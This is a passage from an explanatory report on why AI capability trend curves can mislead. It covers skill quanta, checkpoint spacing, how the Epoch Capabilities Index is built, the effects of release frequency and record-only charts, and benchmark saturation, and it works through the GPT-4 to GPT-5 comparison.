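To turn this into a law about model size, Michaud and colleagues assumed that every quantum uses the same number of parameters. The number of quanta then grows in proportion to size, and the error falls as size^(−*α*). The error falls more slowly with data, as data^(−*α*/(*α*+1)), because a model must encounter examples of a skill some minimum number of times to learn it, and rare skills need more text. With *α* = 1, ten times as much data yields only about three times as many quanta. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026)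 extends the argument to developers who run short of text. Repeated passes over the same text supply no new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much unique text is available.

Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial task made of 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, a small network receives a string of 100 zeros and ones and must work out whether three particular digits contain an odd or an even number of ones. Knowing only two of the three digits does not help. The researchers made some puzzles much more common than others, following a power law with *α* = 0.4. As they added neurons, data or training time, the average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped. The networks solved the puzzles roughly in order of frequency. Because the researchers built the all-or-nothing skills and the power law into the task, the experiment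 proves that sudden steps can produce a smooth scaling curve, but not that they do so in language models.

The team measured loss on about 10 million tokens of real text using Pythia, a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI released in several sizes. The average loss followed a power law across the six smaller models, but the largest did not fit. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, as the theory predicts for a token that depends on a single quantum. Loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggested that these tokens depend on several quanta, and called them polygenic, after traits that depend on many genes.

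That explanation makes the theory hard to refute, because a gradual curve looks the same whether it is the sum of several hidden steps or the model learned the token gradually. The predicted exponents offer a better test, with mixed results. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. It also proposes a "domino" model, in which the number of learned skills grows in proportion to training steps. This model agrees better with published results for the training-step exponent, though the paper does not present it as a full description of scaling.

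*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists other explanations for the order in which models learn skills, including some in which one skill is a prerequisite for another. If several skills share a prerequisite, a model may acquire them all soon after it acquires the prerequisite, and the average would then jump instead of rising smoothly.

### Breakthroughs hidden in the average loss

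Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for sudden steps inside the smooth loss curves of single tokens. They followed small models through training by saving frequent copies, called checkpoints.

Their method, POLCA, treats training as movement. A model with 9 million parameters is a point in a space of 9 million dimensions, and each training step shifts the point a little. Between two neighbouring checkpoints,

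change in loss on a token ≈ sum over directions of (slope of the loss in that direction × distance moved in that direction),

plus a correction for curvature. The researchers chose up to 50 directions in which the loss curved most sharply. They calculated how much movement in each direction had changed the loss on each token, then grouped the tokens whose curves changed together.

In the main experiment, a model learned to add pairs of three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely recovered the position of each digit but not the skill of carrying. At most 51% of the tokens in any such group involved a carry, compared with 97% in one of the POLCA groups. The average loss had levelled off by step 1,000 of 10,000, yet 35.5% of the POLCA groups accelerated most sharply after that point, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss did. A second model, trained on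 Wikipedia, gave similar results for points of grammar, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

These breakthroughs occurred in components of the loss, not necessarily in the model's success at the task. The ordinary loss on the same groups of tokens was smoother, so someone testing the model on arithmetic might not have seen a jump. The share of groups with a late breakthrough also depended on the choice of directions, and fell to 3.1% with random ones. The study defines a breakthrough as the point of greatest acceleration in each curve, and even a gentle curve has such a point. It therefore gives good evidence that an average can conceal changes that happen at different times, but weaker evidence about how abrupt those changes are. Its models were also small, with only 9 million and 40 million parameters.

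### How checkpoint spacing changes the picture

Finding a brief jump requires closely spaced measurements. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured the addition model every 20 training steps and located breakthroughs by comparing the 100 steps before each point with the 100 after it. Saving a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps would have given them about ten readings for the whole run and no way to make that comparison. They warn that fewer checkpoints may be available for larger models, which would weaken the signal.

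Pythia shows how much the spacing can matter. Its developers released checkpoints every 1,000 steps after a denser early stretch, 154 in all up to step 143,000, according to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026). In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), researchers tested the one-billion-parameter version on English grammar. Its accuracy rose from about 50%, the level of guessing, to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of a run of 286 billion. At 2 million tokens per step, the whole rise took place between about step 64 and step 2,000. Different spacings would give very different pictures of it:

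| Spacing of checkpoints | Readings between steps 64 and 2,000 | Appearance of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Every 100 steps | About 20 | A climb whose shape is visible |
| Every 1,000 steps | 2, one of them at the end | A steep line with one point partway |
| Every 10,000 steps | None | A single leap at the start of the run |

More closely spaced measurements also show that the rise included gains in more than one skill. A smaller change at about 1 billion tokens suggests that the model learned agreement with irregular plurals before it could handle sentences with a distracting clause between subject and verb. A chart with widely spaced checkpoints would show both gains as a single jump.

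*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) raises the possibility that widely spaced checkpoints made separate improvements look simultaneous in its own results. In Google's language model BERT, the ability to use context seemed to improve at all context lengths at once. In a version with one grammar-related structure suppressed, the improvements came one after another. This difference may be real, but the standard model's improvements came later in training, when the researchers had fewer checkpoints. Checkpoint spacing can also change when an event appears to happen. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) estimates that coarser sampling could move one turning point inside its models by a few hundred steps.

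More frequent checkpoints do not undo the effect of averaging. A researcher who plots only the average loss, even at every step, will miss a skill that accounts for a thousandth of it. Detecting that skill requires both frequent measurements and a separate score for the skill.

### When the average jumps and ability does not

The opposite error arises when many questions have the same difficulty. In the steady example from the first section, latent capability rises from −2 to +2 logits over 24 months. Suppose a model gets a question right as soon as its capability reaches the question's difficulty. One test has 100 questions with difficulties spread evenly from −2 to +2. Another has 20 questions spread over the same range and 80 questions with a difficulty of 0.9.

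| Month | Latent capability | Score with evenly spread questions | Score with 80 questions at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | −1 | 25% | 5% |
| 12 | 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 18 | +1 | 75% | 95% |
| 24 | +2 | 100% | 100% |

The clustered test gains 80 points at once, shortly before month 18, although latent capability grows no faster then than in any other month.

As long as the questions stay the same, though, an average can't rise faster than its fastest-rising question. The clustered test jumps because each of its questions has a sharp threshold. Questions marked by exact match on a long answer come close to this. If the chance of success on each question instead rose gradually from 12% to 88%, as it does for a single step in the steady example, the average over a hundred equally difficult questions would rise just as gradually.

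A change in the mix of tasks has no such limit. Suppose that models score 80% on coding and 40% on mathematics, that both scores rise by one point a month, and that an index gives the subjects equal weight. The index stands at 60% and would normally reach 61% a month later. But if testers add coding questions until they make up three-quarters of the total, the index reaches 71%:

¾ × 81% + ¼ × 41% = 71%.

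Ten of the eleven points come from the new weights. If the testers instead raise coding's share gradually over ten months, the index gains two points a month rather than one. An analyst would find a bend with a slope ratio of 2, although neither skill had sped up. The old slope would return once the share stopped growing.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

A plain average of benchmarks would jump like this whenever someone added an easy test or retired a saturated one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) reduces the problem by estimating how hard each benchmark is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind developed together. It adapts item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different tests.

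The method gives each model one number, its capability, and each benchmark two, its difficulty and its slope. They predict a score through an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. How steeply the score rises with capability depends on how much a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, as in the clustered test, scores rise sharply over a narrow range of capability.

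Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, the same estimated difficulty, 145.4 on the index. But WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has one of 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should therefore rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A chart of ARC-AGI scores alone would show more than twice the gain of a WeirdML chart for the same improvement.

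The capabilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth of all possible pairs. They excluded models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They then chose the values that made the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores as small as possible, with a small penalty on large values. The calculation did not use release dates, so the nearly straight line that the leading models' estimated capabilities follow over time is a finding rather than an assumption.

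Overlapping benchmarks allow the method to compare models that nobody has tested on the same questions. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that two benchmarks both have a slope of 1:

- The older benchmark has a difficulty of 0. An older model scores 73% on it, so its capability is +1.
- The older model scores 50% on the newer benchmark, which must therefore have a difficulty of +1.
- A newer model scores 73% on the newer benchmark. Its capability is one logit above that difficulty, or +2.

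The newer model was never tested on the older benchmark, but the method predicts that it would score 88%. In practice, the data contain many such chains, and the joint fit finds the values that best match all of them.

The scores do not determine the scale. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the benchmark slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave the benchmark WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. These choices are arbitrary, but they do not affect the search for a bend in the trend. Shifting the scale does not change the trend's slope, and stretching it multiplies the slopes before and after a breakpoint by the same factor, so the slope ratio stays the same.

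Refitting the index with new models and new results can change the scores of old models whose own data have not changed, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains. An analyst who combines old scores from one version of the index with new scores from another may therefore find a jump where the versions meet.

Since the 2025 paper, Epoch AI has replaced the single best fit with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for each number. It now includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. Epoch AI's *Overview* reports the number of benchmarks as 41.

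The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, and benchmarks agree well enough to make this reasonable. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank models and finds a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The ECI also agrees with indices built separately. *Messier* (2026) ranks models using their results on individual tasks, as traditional item response theory does, and a simpler curve with the same slope for every task. Its ranking of 74 models correlates with the ECI at 0.84. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares the ECI with an index based on different benchmarks and finds a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. The frontier advanced at similar rates on both, 1.16 standard deviations a year on the ECI and 1.24 on the other index.

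This agreement supports the ECI's broad ranking and its average pace, but it is weaker evidence for bends in its trend. Two indices can rank models in the same order while one rises in a straight line and the other curves upwards.

### How construction can bend the index

The newest models are the hardest to place because few benchmarks are difficult enough for them. On the flat upper part of the S-curve, a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, between those of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, going from 50% to 51% implies a gain of 0.4 index points, compared with 2.3 points from 95% to 96% and about 7 from 98% to 99%. If a model had few other informative scores, a single lucky answer near the top could look like months of progress.

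The size of such gains depends on the assumed curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100%, and it fitted their data about as well as the S-curve. Under the S-curve, a rise from 90% to 98% represents about five times the capability gain of a rise from 50% to 58%, while under the straight line the two gains are equal. The choice hardly matters for models that score near the middle on many benchmarks, but it could matter a good deal for a leading model that scores near the top on most of them.

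When most models score close to zero on a very hard new benchmark, the data cover only the flat lower part of its curve. Ho and colleagues think their method likely overestimates the difficulty of such tests. The first model to do well on one may then get too high a capability estimate until further results correct it. The model's scores on other benchmarks limit the error, but a recent model may have few of them. People also write new benchmarks in response to what current models can do, so the supply of suitable tests depends on the models. The essay *General capability* similarly objects to reading too much into the index.

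When few scores link two generations of models, an error in one score can shift the estimates for a whole generation. In the worked example, the older model's score of 50% on the newer benchmark was the only link. If it had scored 62% because of a better prompt, the estimated difficulty of the newer benchmark would have fallen from +1 to +0.5, and the estimated ability of every newer model tested only on that benchmark would have dropped by half a logit. The chart would then show a false slowdown between the generations, while an unusually low score would produce a false jump. More links reduce this risk because their errors partly cancel out.

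*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses a similar method to adjust AI prices for quality. It first checks the linking benchmarks, then repeats the analysis with a new set of links. It also pulls its least certain capability estimates towards the typical level of models released at about the same time. This helps prevent false jumps in the index when data is sparse, but it could also shrink a real jump by a new model with only a few scores.

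The mix of skills behind the index also changes, even if nobody adds a benchmark. A benchmark is most informative about models near its difficulty. In the current version of the ECI, with equal slopes and noise, a score of 50% is roughly five times as informative about a model's capability as a score of 95%. As leading models saturate the mathematics tests, for instance, their index scores depend more on the coding or agent tasks they still find difficult (agent tasks require a model to take many actions, such as operating a computer). If models have lately improved faster at those tasks than at mathematics, the index may rise faster because it now depends more on them.

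New benchmarks can shift the emphasis further. Ho and colleagues fit the average score on each benchmark rather than the answers to individual questions, so the number of questions does not determine a benchmark's weight. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make the skill it tests count about twice as much, even though the questions and answers are the same. Adding many new coding benchmarks would similarly make coding count for more.

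Models differ enough across subjects for this to matter. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes versions of the index that keep the estimated difficulties and slopes but score each model only on mathematics or only on software engineering, so a model might have a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models score higher on software engineering than on the general index, and lower on mathematics. For Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, however, the mathematics score was within one point of the general ECI, a smaller gap than for earlier models.

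A constant strength in software would raise every Claude model's score by a similar amount without changing the slope, but a changing balance between subjects can change the slope because the mix of benchmarks helps or hurts each new release by a different amount. Epoch AI scales the domain versions to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they cannot show whether coding has sped up relative to mathematics, though they can show a one-off jump by a model in one subject.

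Ho and colleagues tested how much the choice of benchmarks matters by dropping some of them at random and repeating the fit 100 times. In the full data, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The repeated fits had a median of 0.54, with 95% of them between 0.43 and 0.64. The average pace is therefore fairly robust to the choice of benchmarks, though the top of that range is about one and a half times the bottom. A slope ratio is probably more sensitive to that choice, because it compares two shorter periods, each with fewer models.

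To check whether AI companies' attention to particular benchmarks distorts the results, they also compared benchmarks for which at least one large developer had published its own scores with benchmarks for which none had. Estimated capabilities were only 0.12 units higher on the first group, a little over a fifth of a year's progress, and random groupings often produced a difference as large. This is reassuring about published scores as a whole, but they compared average levels and did not test for a bias that grew over time.

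### Why Anthropic's index can disagree with the public one

Anthropic maintains its own version of the index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), to watch for changes in the pace of its models' progress. It introduced the AECI in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on that model's abilities and risks. The AECI uses Epoch AI's method and combines the public data with Anthropic's own on a shared difficulty scale. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal.

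Only a few models and benchmarks link the internal results to the public ones, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores directly with public ECI scores. An error in those links would affect comparisons between Claude and other companies' models more than comparisons between successive Claude models, which depend more on links among the internal benchmarks.

Even with perfect links, the two indices could disagree about the same model because they test different things. Suppose a new Claude improves by 10 index points on coding and 4 on mathematics, and the usual gain between releases is 7 points. An index that weights the subjects equally shows a gain of 7, which is on trend. An index that gives coding four-fifths of the weight shows 8.8, which is above trend. Each index is accurate for its own mix of tasks. Anthropic regards the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. It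 uses the capability benchmarks its staff regularly track, and acknowledges that this is a form of selection.

Testing methods also differ. Anthropic treats the same model with and without written-out reasoning as two models and plots whichever configuration scores highest. The public index combines Epoch AI's own tests with results from developers and independent leaderboards, which may use different prompts, tools and amounts of computing. A configuration that helps one model more than it helps its predecessor can therefore change the measured gain between them.

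A larger set of benchmarks has not solved the shortage of hard ones. Most benchmarks in the AECI were too easy to place Claude Mythos Preview precisely, so its error bars were wide. Anthropic calculated the error bars by repeating the fit 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This shows how much the score depends on particular benchmarks in the set, but not how adding hard ones would change it.

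Anthropic also reran the whole fit as of each past release date, using only the data available then. This checks whether a new model always looks like a break in the trend until later results settle its position. Anthropic found that the slope ratio was fairly stable when it removed families of benchmarks or groups of models. Outsiders can apply the method to public scores, but they cannot reproduce the AECI itself because many of its benchmarks are not public. If the two indices disagree about a Claude model, outsiders therefore cannot readily tell whether the cause is the mix of tasks, the links between the data or the way Anthropic ran the tests.

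## How the timing of model releases shapes the curve

Even an index that measured ability perfectly would leave gaps in a chart, because outsiders can test a model only after a company releases it. Steady progress inside the companies therefore becomes visible in separate gains. If companies release each model as soon as it is ready,

visible gain ≈ rate of progress × time since the last release.

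In the steady example, yearly releases each show a gain of 2 logits, or 38 percentage points of success on a single step. Releases every two months each show a gain of a third of a logit, or between 4 and 8 points. Both series reach +2 after two years, but anyone who judged progress by the latest release alone would think the yearly series was improving much faster. A gain indicates the pace of progress only when divided by the time since the previous release.

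### Records and lucky scores

Charts of the frontier usually keep only the models that set a record. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* began with 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept 17. This filter can exclude strong models. In data that Epoch AI used in September 2026, Anthropic has 14 reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Only one set a record, so the other 13 do not affect the frontier trend.

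Keeping only record scores also favours lucky measurements. Among equally able models, the one with the most favourable measurement error sets the record. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the better of two scores is on average 0.6 standard deviations too high. The best of 4 is about 1.0 too high, the best of 8 about 1.4 and the best of 16 about 1.8.

More frequent releases therefore raise the apparent frontier even if the models are no better. Suppose that measurements in the steady example have a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, and that the number of equally able models at the frontier grows from 4 to 16 within a year. The record is 0.31 logits too high at the start and 0.53 at the end, so the frontier appears to gain 2.2 logits that year instead of 2. Once the number of models stops growing, the record remains too high, but the slope returns to 2 logits a year.

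Four models released between April and July 2026 suggest how large this effect on the ECI could be. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 all scored between 161.1 and 162.5, with margins of error that imply a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. If they were equally capable and their errors were independent, the best score would be nearly 2 points too high, or about seven weeks of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for reasoning models. The real bias is probably smaller, because independent errors of that size would usually scatter four scores more widely. The models were tested on many of the same benchmarks, so they probably share some of their errors.

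Small changes in estimated scores can decide whether a model counts as a record. In July 2026, Epoch AI estimated GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Claude Fable 5, released later, at 161.0. By September it had revised the estimates to 161.7 and 162.5, which made Fable 5 a record although neither model had changed. If a record score is too high by chance, the next few models may be better but score slightly lower, and the chart then shows a jump followed by a plateau.

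### Four ways to prepare the data

Before looking for a change in the trend, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepared its data in four ways:

- **Records only:** one point for each model that beat all earlier ones, placed at its release date.
- **Named flagship models:** the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants.
- **Best score carried forward:** one point for every day, equal to the record on that day.
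- **Straight lines between records:** one point for every day, on a line drawn from each record to the next.

Changing the release schedule in the steady example makes the differences clear. The companies now release a model every six months in the first year and every two months in the second, nine in total. The models released at months 0, 12 and 24 are flagships. Testers measure each model without error, and the true slope is 0.167 logits a month throughout.

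| Preparation | Shape on the chart | Slope in year 1 | Slope in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | Nine points on a straight line, crowded into the second year | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Named flagship models | Three points on the same line | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Best score carried forward | A staircase, first with rises of 1 logit, then of one third | 0.125 | 0.162 |
| Straight lines between records | An unbroken straight line | 0.167 | 0.167 |

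Only the staircase has a false bend, with a fitted slope about 1.3 times as steep in the second year as in the first. It lies below the true line by the amount of progress since the last release, which averages half a logit in the first year and a sixth of a logit in the second. The shrinking of this gap looks like extra progress. A staircase of *K* equal steps has a fitted slope of 1 − 1/*K*² times the true slope. That factor is 3/4 for the first year's two steps and 35/36 for the second year's six.

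A chart of records alone places every model correctly, but a line fitted to those records gives more weight to periods with many releases. Seven of the nine releases fall between months 12 and 24, so if the true trend curves, a single fitted line will mostly describe the second year. The uneven weighting doesn't matter if all the points lie on one line. Drawing straight lines between records gives each month the same weight without creating a staircase, so release timing no longer affects the fit. Epoch AI gives this as its reason for using the method.

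Drawing lines between record scores does not remove the lucky ones, because the lines still pass through them. Luck biases a chart of flagship models less, since analysts choose those models by name rather than by score, but the names depend on marketing. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro set a record at 161.7, while the less expensive GPT-5.5, released the same day, scored 158.7. A records-only chart includes the extra 3 points, but a chart of mainline models would probably leave them out.

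Straight lines also have weaknesses. They turn two years of the example into about 730 daily values from only nine measurements, so a standard formula for statistical error would make the trend look far more certain than it is. Epoch AI instead removed blocks covering a tenth of the days and checked whether the same curve still fitted best. The lines also make any sudden gain between two releases look gradual, and they cannot extend beyond the latest record.

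Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusion about acceleration with all four preparations of the data, so a change in how often models were released is unlikely to fully explain the acceleration.

### How much more often companies release models

The following table uses Epoch AI's September 2026 data to show how the frequency of model releases has changed. It counts the dates on which each company released at least one model in the data, and the number of new ECI records from GPT-4 onwards. The index leaves out models with too few benchmark scores, so the companies' true totals are higher.

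| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Google | 2 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| New records, all companies | 1 | 6 | 7 | 4 |

The three companies together went from 8 release dates in 2023 to 28 in 2025. The number of records rose sharply only once, between 2023 and 2024, and most of the later increase in releases came from models that set no record. GPT-4 led the index for about a year. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the median lead since then has been about seven weeks.

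A staircase chart that compares 2023 with later years is therefore likely to exaggerate any acceleration. Comparing 2025 with 2026 avoids this problem, because records came at about the same pace in both. The bias from lucky scores may still have grown, since each record is now the highest score among more models. The average record added 2.7 points in 2024, 1.8 in 2025 and 1.9 in the first half of 2026.

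Releases have become more frequent partly because new competitors have entered the field. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted 67 flagship releases by seven companies and found that the average gap between them fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. The gaps at individual companies were much longer. Anthropic's fell from 116 days in 2024 to 29 in 2026, and OpenAI's from 103 to 35. If six companies each followed the steady example and released one model a year, staggered two months apart, each company's own chart would show a gain of 2 logits with each release, while a chart of the whole field would show gains of a third of a logit.

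These counts depend on what qualifies as a flagship. Segreto found none from Meta between April 2025 and July 2026, but Epoch AI's data include Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026 with a score of 152.6. One company's trend can also differ from the frontier's. Muse Spark scored 19.5 points more than Llama 4 Maverick, released a year earlier, while the record rose by 13.9 points over that year. A chart of Meta's models alone would show an unusually fast year, though the company was partly catching up and was still 6 points below the record.

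Google's models improved in 2026 while its next flagship was delayed. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google had expected to release in June, was still not out in early September. The Flash models are smaller and cheaper than the Pro models, but the third, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 157.1 on the ECI in August, against 154.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February. A chart of only Google's Pro models would have shown no progress in that time.

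Google told investors in July that it would release models and updates almost monthly, according to Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*. By November it was releasing them faster, with Gemini 4 Neon coming out three weeks after Gemini 4 Carbon. In Google's comparison table, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced, Neon scores 61 and Carbon 60 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and Neon's price is a quarter lower. A gain of one point every three weeks would add up to about 17 points in a year, but one pair of models is too little evidence for that estimate.

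### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the clearest case of a large total gain that looked small. In March 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 (Fortune, 2024). When GPT-5 arrived, several publications took its modest lead over other recent models as a sign that AI progress was slowing.

Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* objected that these comparisons were unequal. Critics compared GPT-5 with models only a few months old, whereas people had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. OpenAI had also released several stronger models between the two. The table gives their scores on the ECI and their time horizons at a 50% success rate, as METR estimated them:

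| Model | Release | ECI | Gain on the row above | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | – | 5 minutes |
| GPT-4o (updated version) | November 2024 | 129.4 | 3.2 | 9 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 13.3 | 39 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 4.4 | 91 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.9 | 137 minutes |

GPT-5 scored 23.8 points above GPT-4, but only 2.9 points above o3. Anyone following each release had seen 88% of the total gain before GPT-5 appeared. About three-quarters of it came with the first two generations of reasoning models, between September 2024 and April 2025. Obsolete notes that OpenAI could have given o3 the name GPT-5, which would probably have seemed more deserved. A chart of flagships would then have shown a much larger gain from the same models.

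Adjusted for the time between releases, the gains look steadier than the press reaction suggested. Epoch AI reports that the time horizon grew 36-fold in the 34 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so it doubled every six to seven months in both periods. From o3 to GPT-5 it grew only 1.5-fold, but that took less than four months, which again implies a doubling time of about six months.

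This close agreement is partly luck. METR's interval for GPT-5 runs from 67 to 271 minutes, so we can't tell from the two most recent models whether progress had slowed in those last few months. The 29-month average also combines a slow period before the first reasoning models with a fast one after them. It is good evidence only that progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was, overall, no slower than from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

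Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) attributes the disappointment with GPT-5 to more frequent releases rather than a slowdown. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* had similarly argued when the model came out that progress felt slower because each of the many releases was a smaller advance. There were other causes too. OpenAI needed GPT-5 to be cheap enough for a mass market, so it may not have been the strongest model the company could have released, although the formula for the visible gain assumes it was. Some comparisons also used tests on which GPT-4 had already scored so high that no later model could gain much.

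The choice of starting model also affects the total. For three comparisons, Epoch AI could not find scores for the original GPT-4, so it used versions from June 2023 or April 2024. It treats the resulting gains as a loose lower bound because these later versions might already have included some of the improvement.

### Release dates and training dates

A release date also comes later than the ability it is meant to record. A company may finish training a model months before the public can use it. If this delay is always the same, the whole curve moves to the right and keeps its shape. If the delay changes,

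apparent slope ÷ true slope = time between the ends of training ÷ time between releases.

In the steady example, suppose the company finishes training its first model at month 0 and its last at month 24, and releases them at months 6 and 26. The delay before release shrinks from six months to two, so outsiders see a gain of 4 logits in 20 months instead of 24, a slope 1.2 times the true one. The effect lasts only while the delay is shrinking, and the delay can shrink by six months at most, because a company cannot release a model before training it. Delays that grow, for instance because of longer safety testing, make progress look slower.

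The delay between training and releasing a model probably shortened after GPT-4. Obsolete points out that OpenAI already had a far more capable model when it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, and that competitors later began to release models almost as soon as they had trained them. Part of the leap the public saw in March 2023 was therefore progress OpenAI had made earlier. It is hard to say how much shorter delays contributed to later trends, because companies seldom publish when training ended.

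Even a model's public dates can differ by months. Epoch AI lists o3 with a publication date of 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced it, and a release date of 16 April 2025. The gain of 4.4 ECI points from o1 to o3 took four months by release date but three days by announcement date, assuming that the model OpenAI announced was as capable as the one it released.

An updated model can cause a similar error if analysts give its score the date of an earlier version. In the data for *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro has a single score of 132.3, dated May 2024. The September 2026 data list two versions, one from May 2024 that scored 127.2 and an update from September 2024 that scored 132.7. The earlier data therefore seem to have placed about 5 points of progress four months too early. The May date affects the frontier trend because 132.3 was a record at that point,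 which kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June with a score of 130, from setting one.

Some models do useful work before the public can test them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that Anthropic's partners were already using Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before its public release. A model that a company uses only internally does not appear on the public chart. A backlog of pretraining improvements could also reach the public in one release and look like a jump. Obsolete argues that a company that automated AI research would have strong reasons to keep the discovery secret and use it to improve its own systems. The public frontier might then continue on its old slope while capability inside that company rose much faster.

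## How the life of a benchmark shapes the curve

A newly released model changes a trend only if some benchmark can distinguish it from earlier models. A benchmark can do this only between its floor, where every model fails, and its ceiling, where every model passes. At either extreme, scores are about equal however much the models differ.

### From floor to ceiling

On the S-shaped curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score of 10% lies 2.2 logits below the midpoint and a score of 90% lies 2.2 above it. Therefore

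capability gain from 10% to 90% = 4.4 ÷ slope of the benchmark.

With the slopes given earlier, this stretch is 55 index points for WeirdML and 21 for ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier advances 14 points a year with reasoning models. At that rate, it would cross the stretch in nearly four years on WeirdML and a year and a half on ARC-AGI. A benchmark goes from too hard to saturated faster when its questions are similar in difficulty.

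Low scores can conceal a lot of progress. Rising from 1% to 10% takes 2.4 logits, more than half of what it takes to rise from 10% to 90%, but it looks small on a chart of percentage scores. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) introduced a harder successor to the original ARC-AGI puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. On the original puzzles, five years of progress raised scores from 17%, for the program that won a 2020 contest on them, to 53%, for OpenAI's o3. On the new puzzles, the same two systems scored 1.6% and 3.0%. The paper treats scores below 5% as mostly noise, so the new test didn't show this progress.

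A benchmark's ceiling can be below 100% if some questions are faulty or ambiguous. *Results*, a table kept by ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, lists ten entries from June to November 2026 that all score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. The same ten range from 89.2% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

### Built to be failed, dropped when solved

Few people would publish a new benchmark that current models already pass. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) calls the gap between AI and human intelligence "a moving target" that requires new versions of the benchmark as AI advances, and ARC Prize releases one roughly every year. Other new tests also start out too hard for current models. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of them, including the two that lead the ECI, met the standard expected of an employee.

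This selection guarantees that the curve starts flat. Evaluators then lose interest in a test that leading models have solved, and retiring it hides the slow end of the curve. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85% target in the ARC-AGI-2 contest in December 2026, which ended a format that began in 2024.

Suppose that capability rises by 2 logits a year, as in the steady example, and that testers introduce a benchmark with a slope of 1 when the best model scores 2% on it. They drop it after three years:

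| Years after launch | Best score | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | – |
| 1 | 13% | 11 points |
| 2 | 53% | 40 points |
| 3 | 89% | 36 points |
| 4 (after retirement) | 98% | 9 points |

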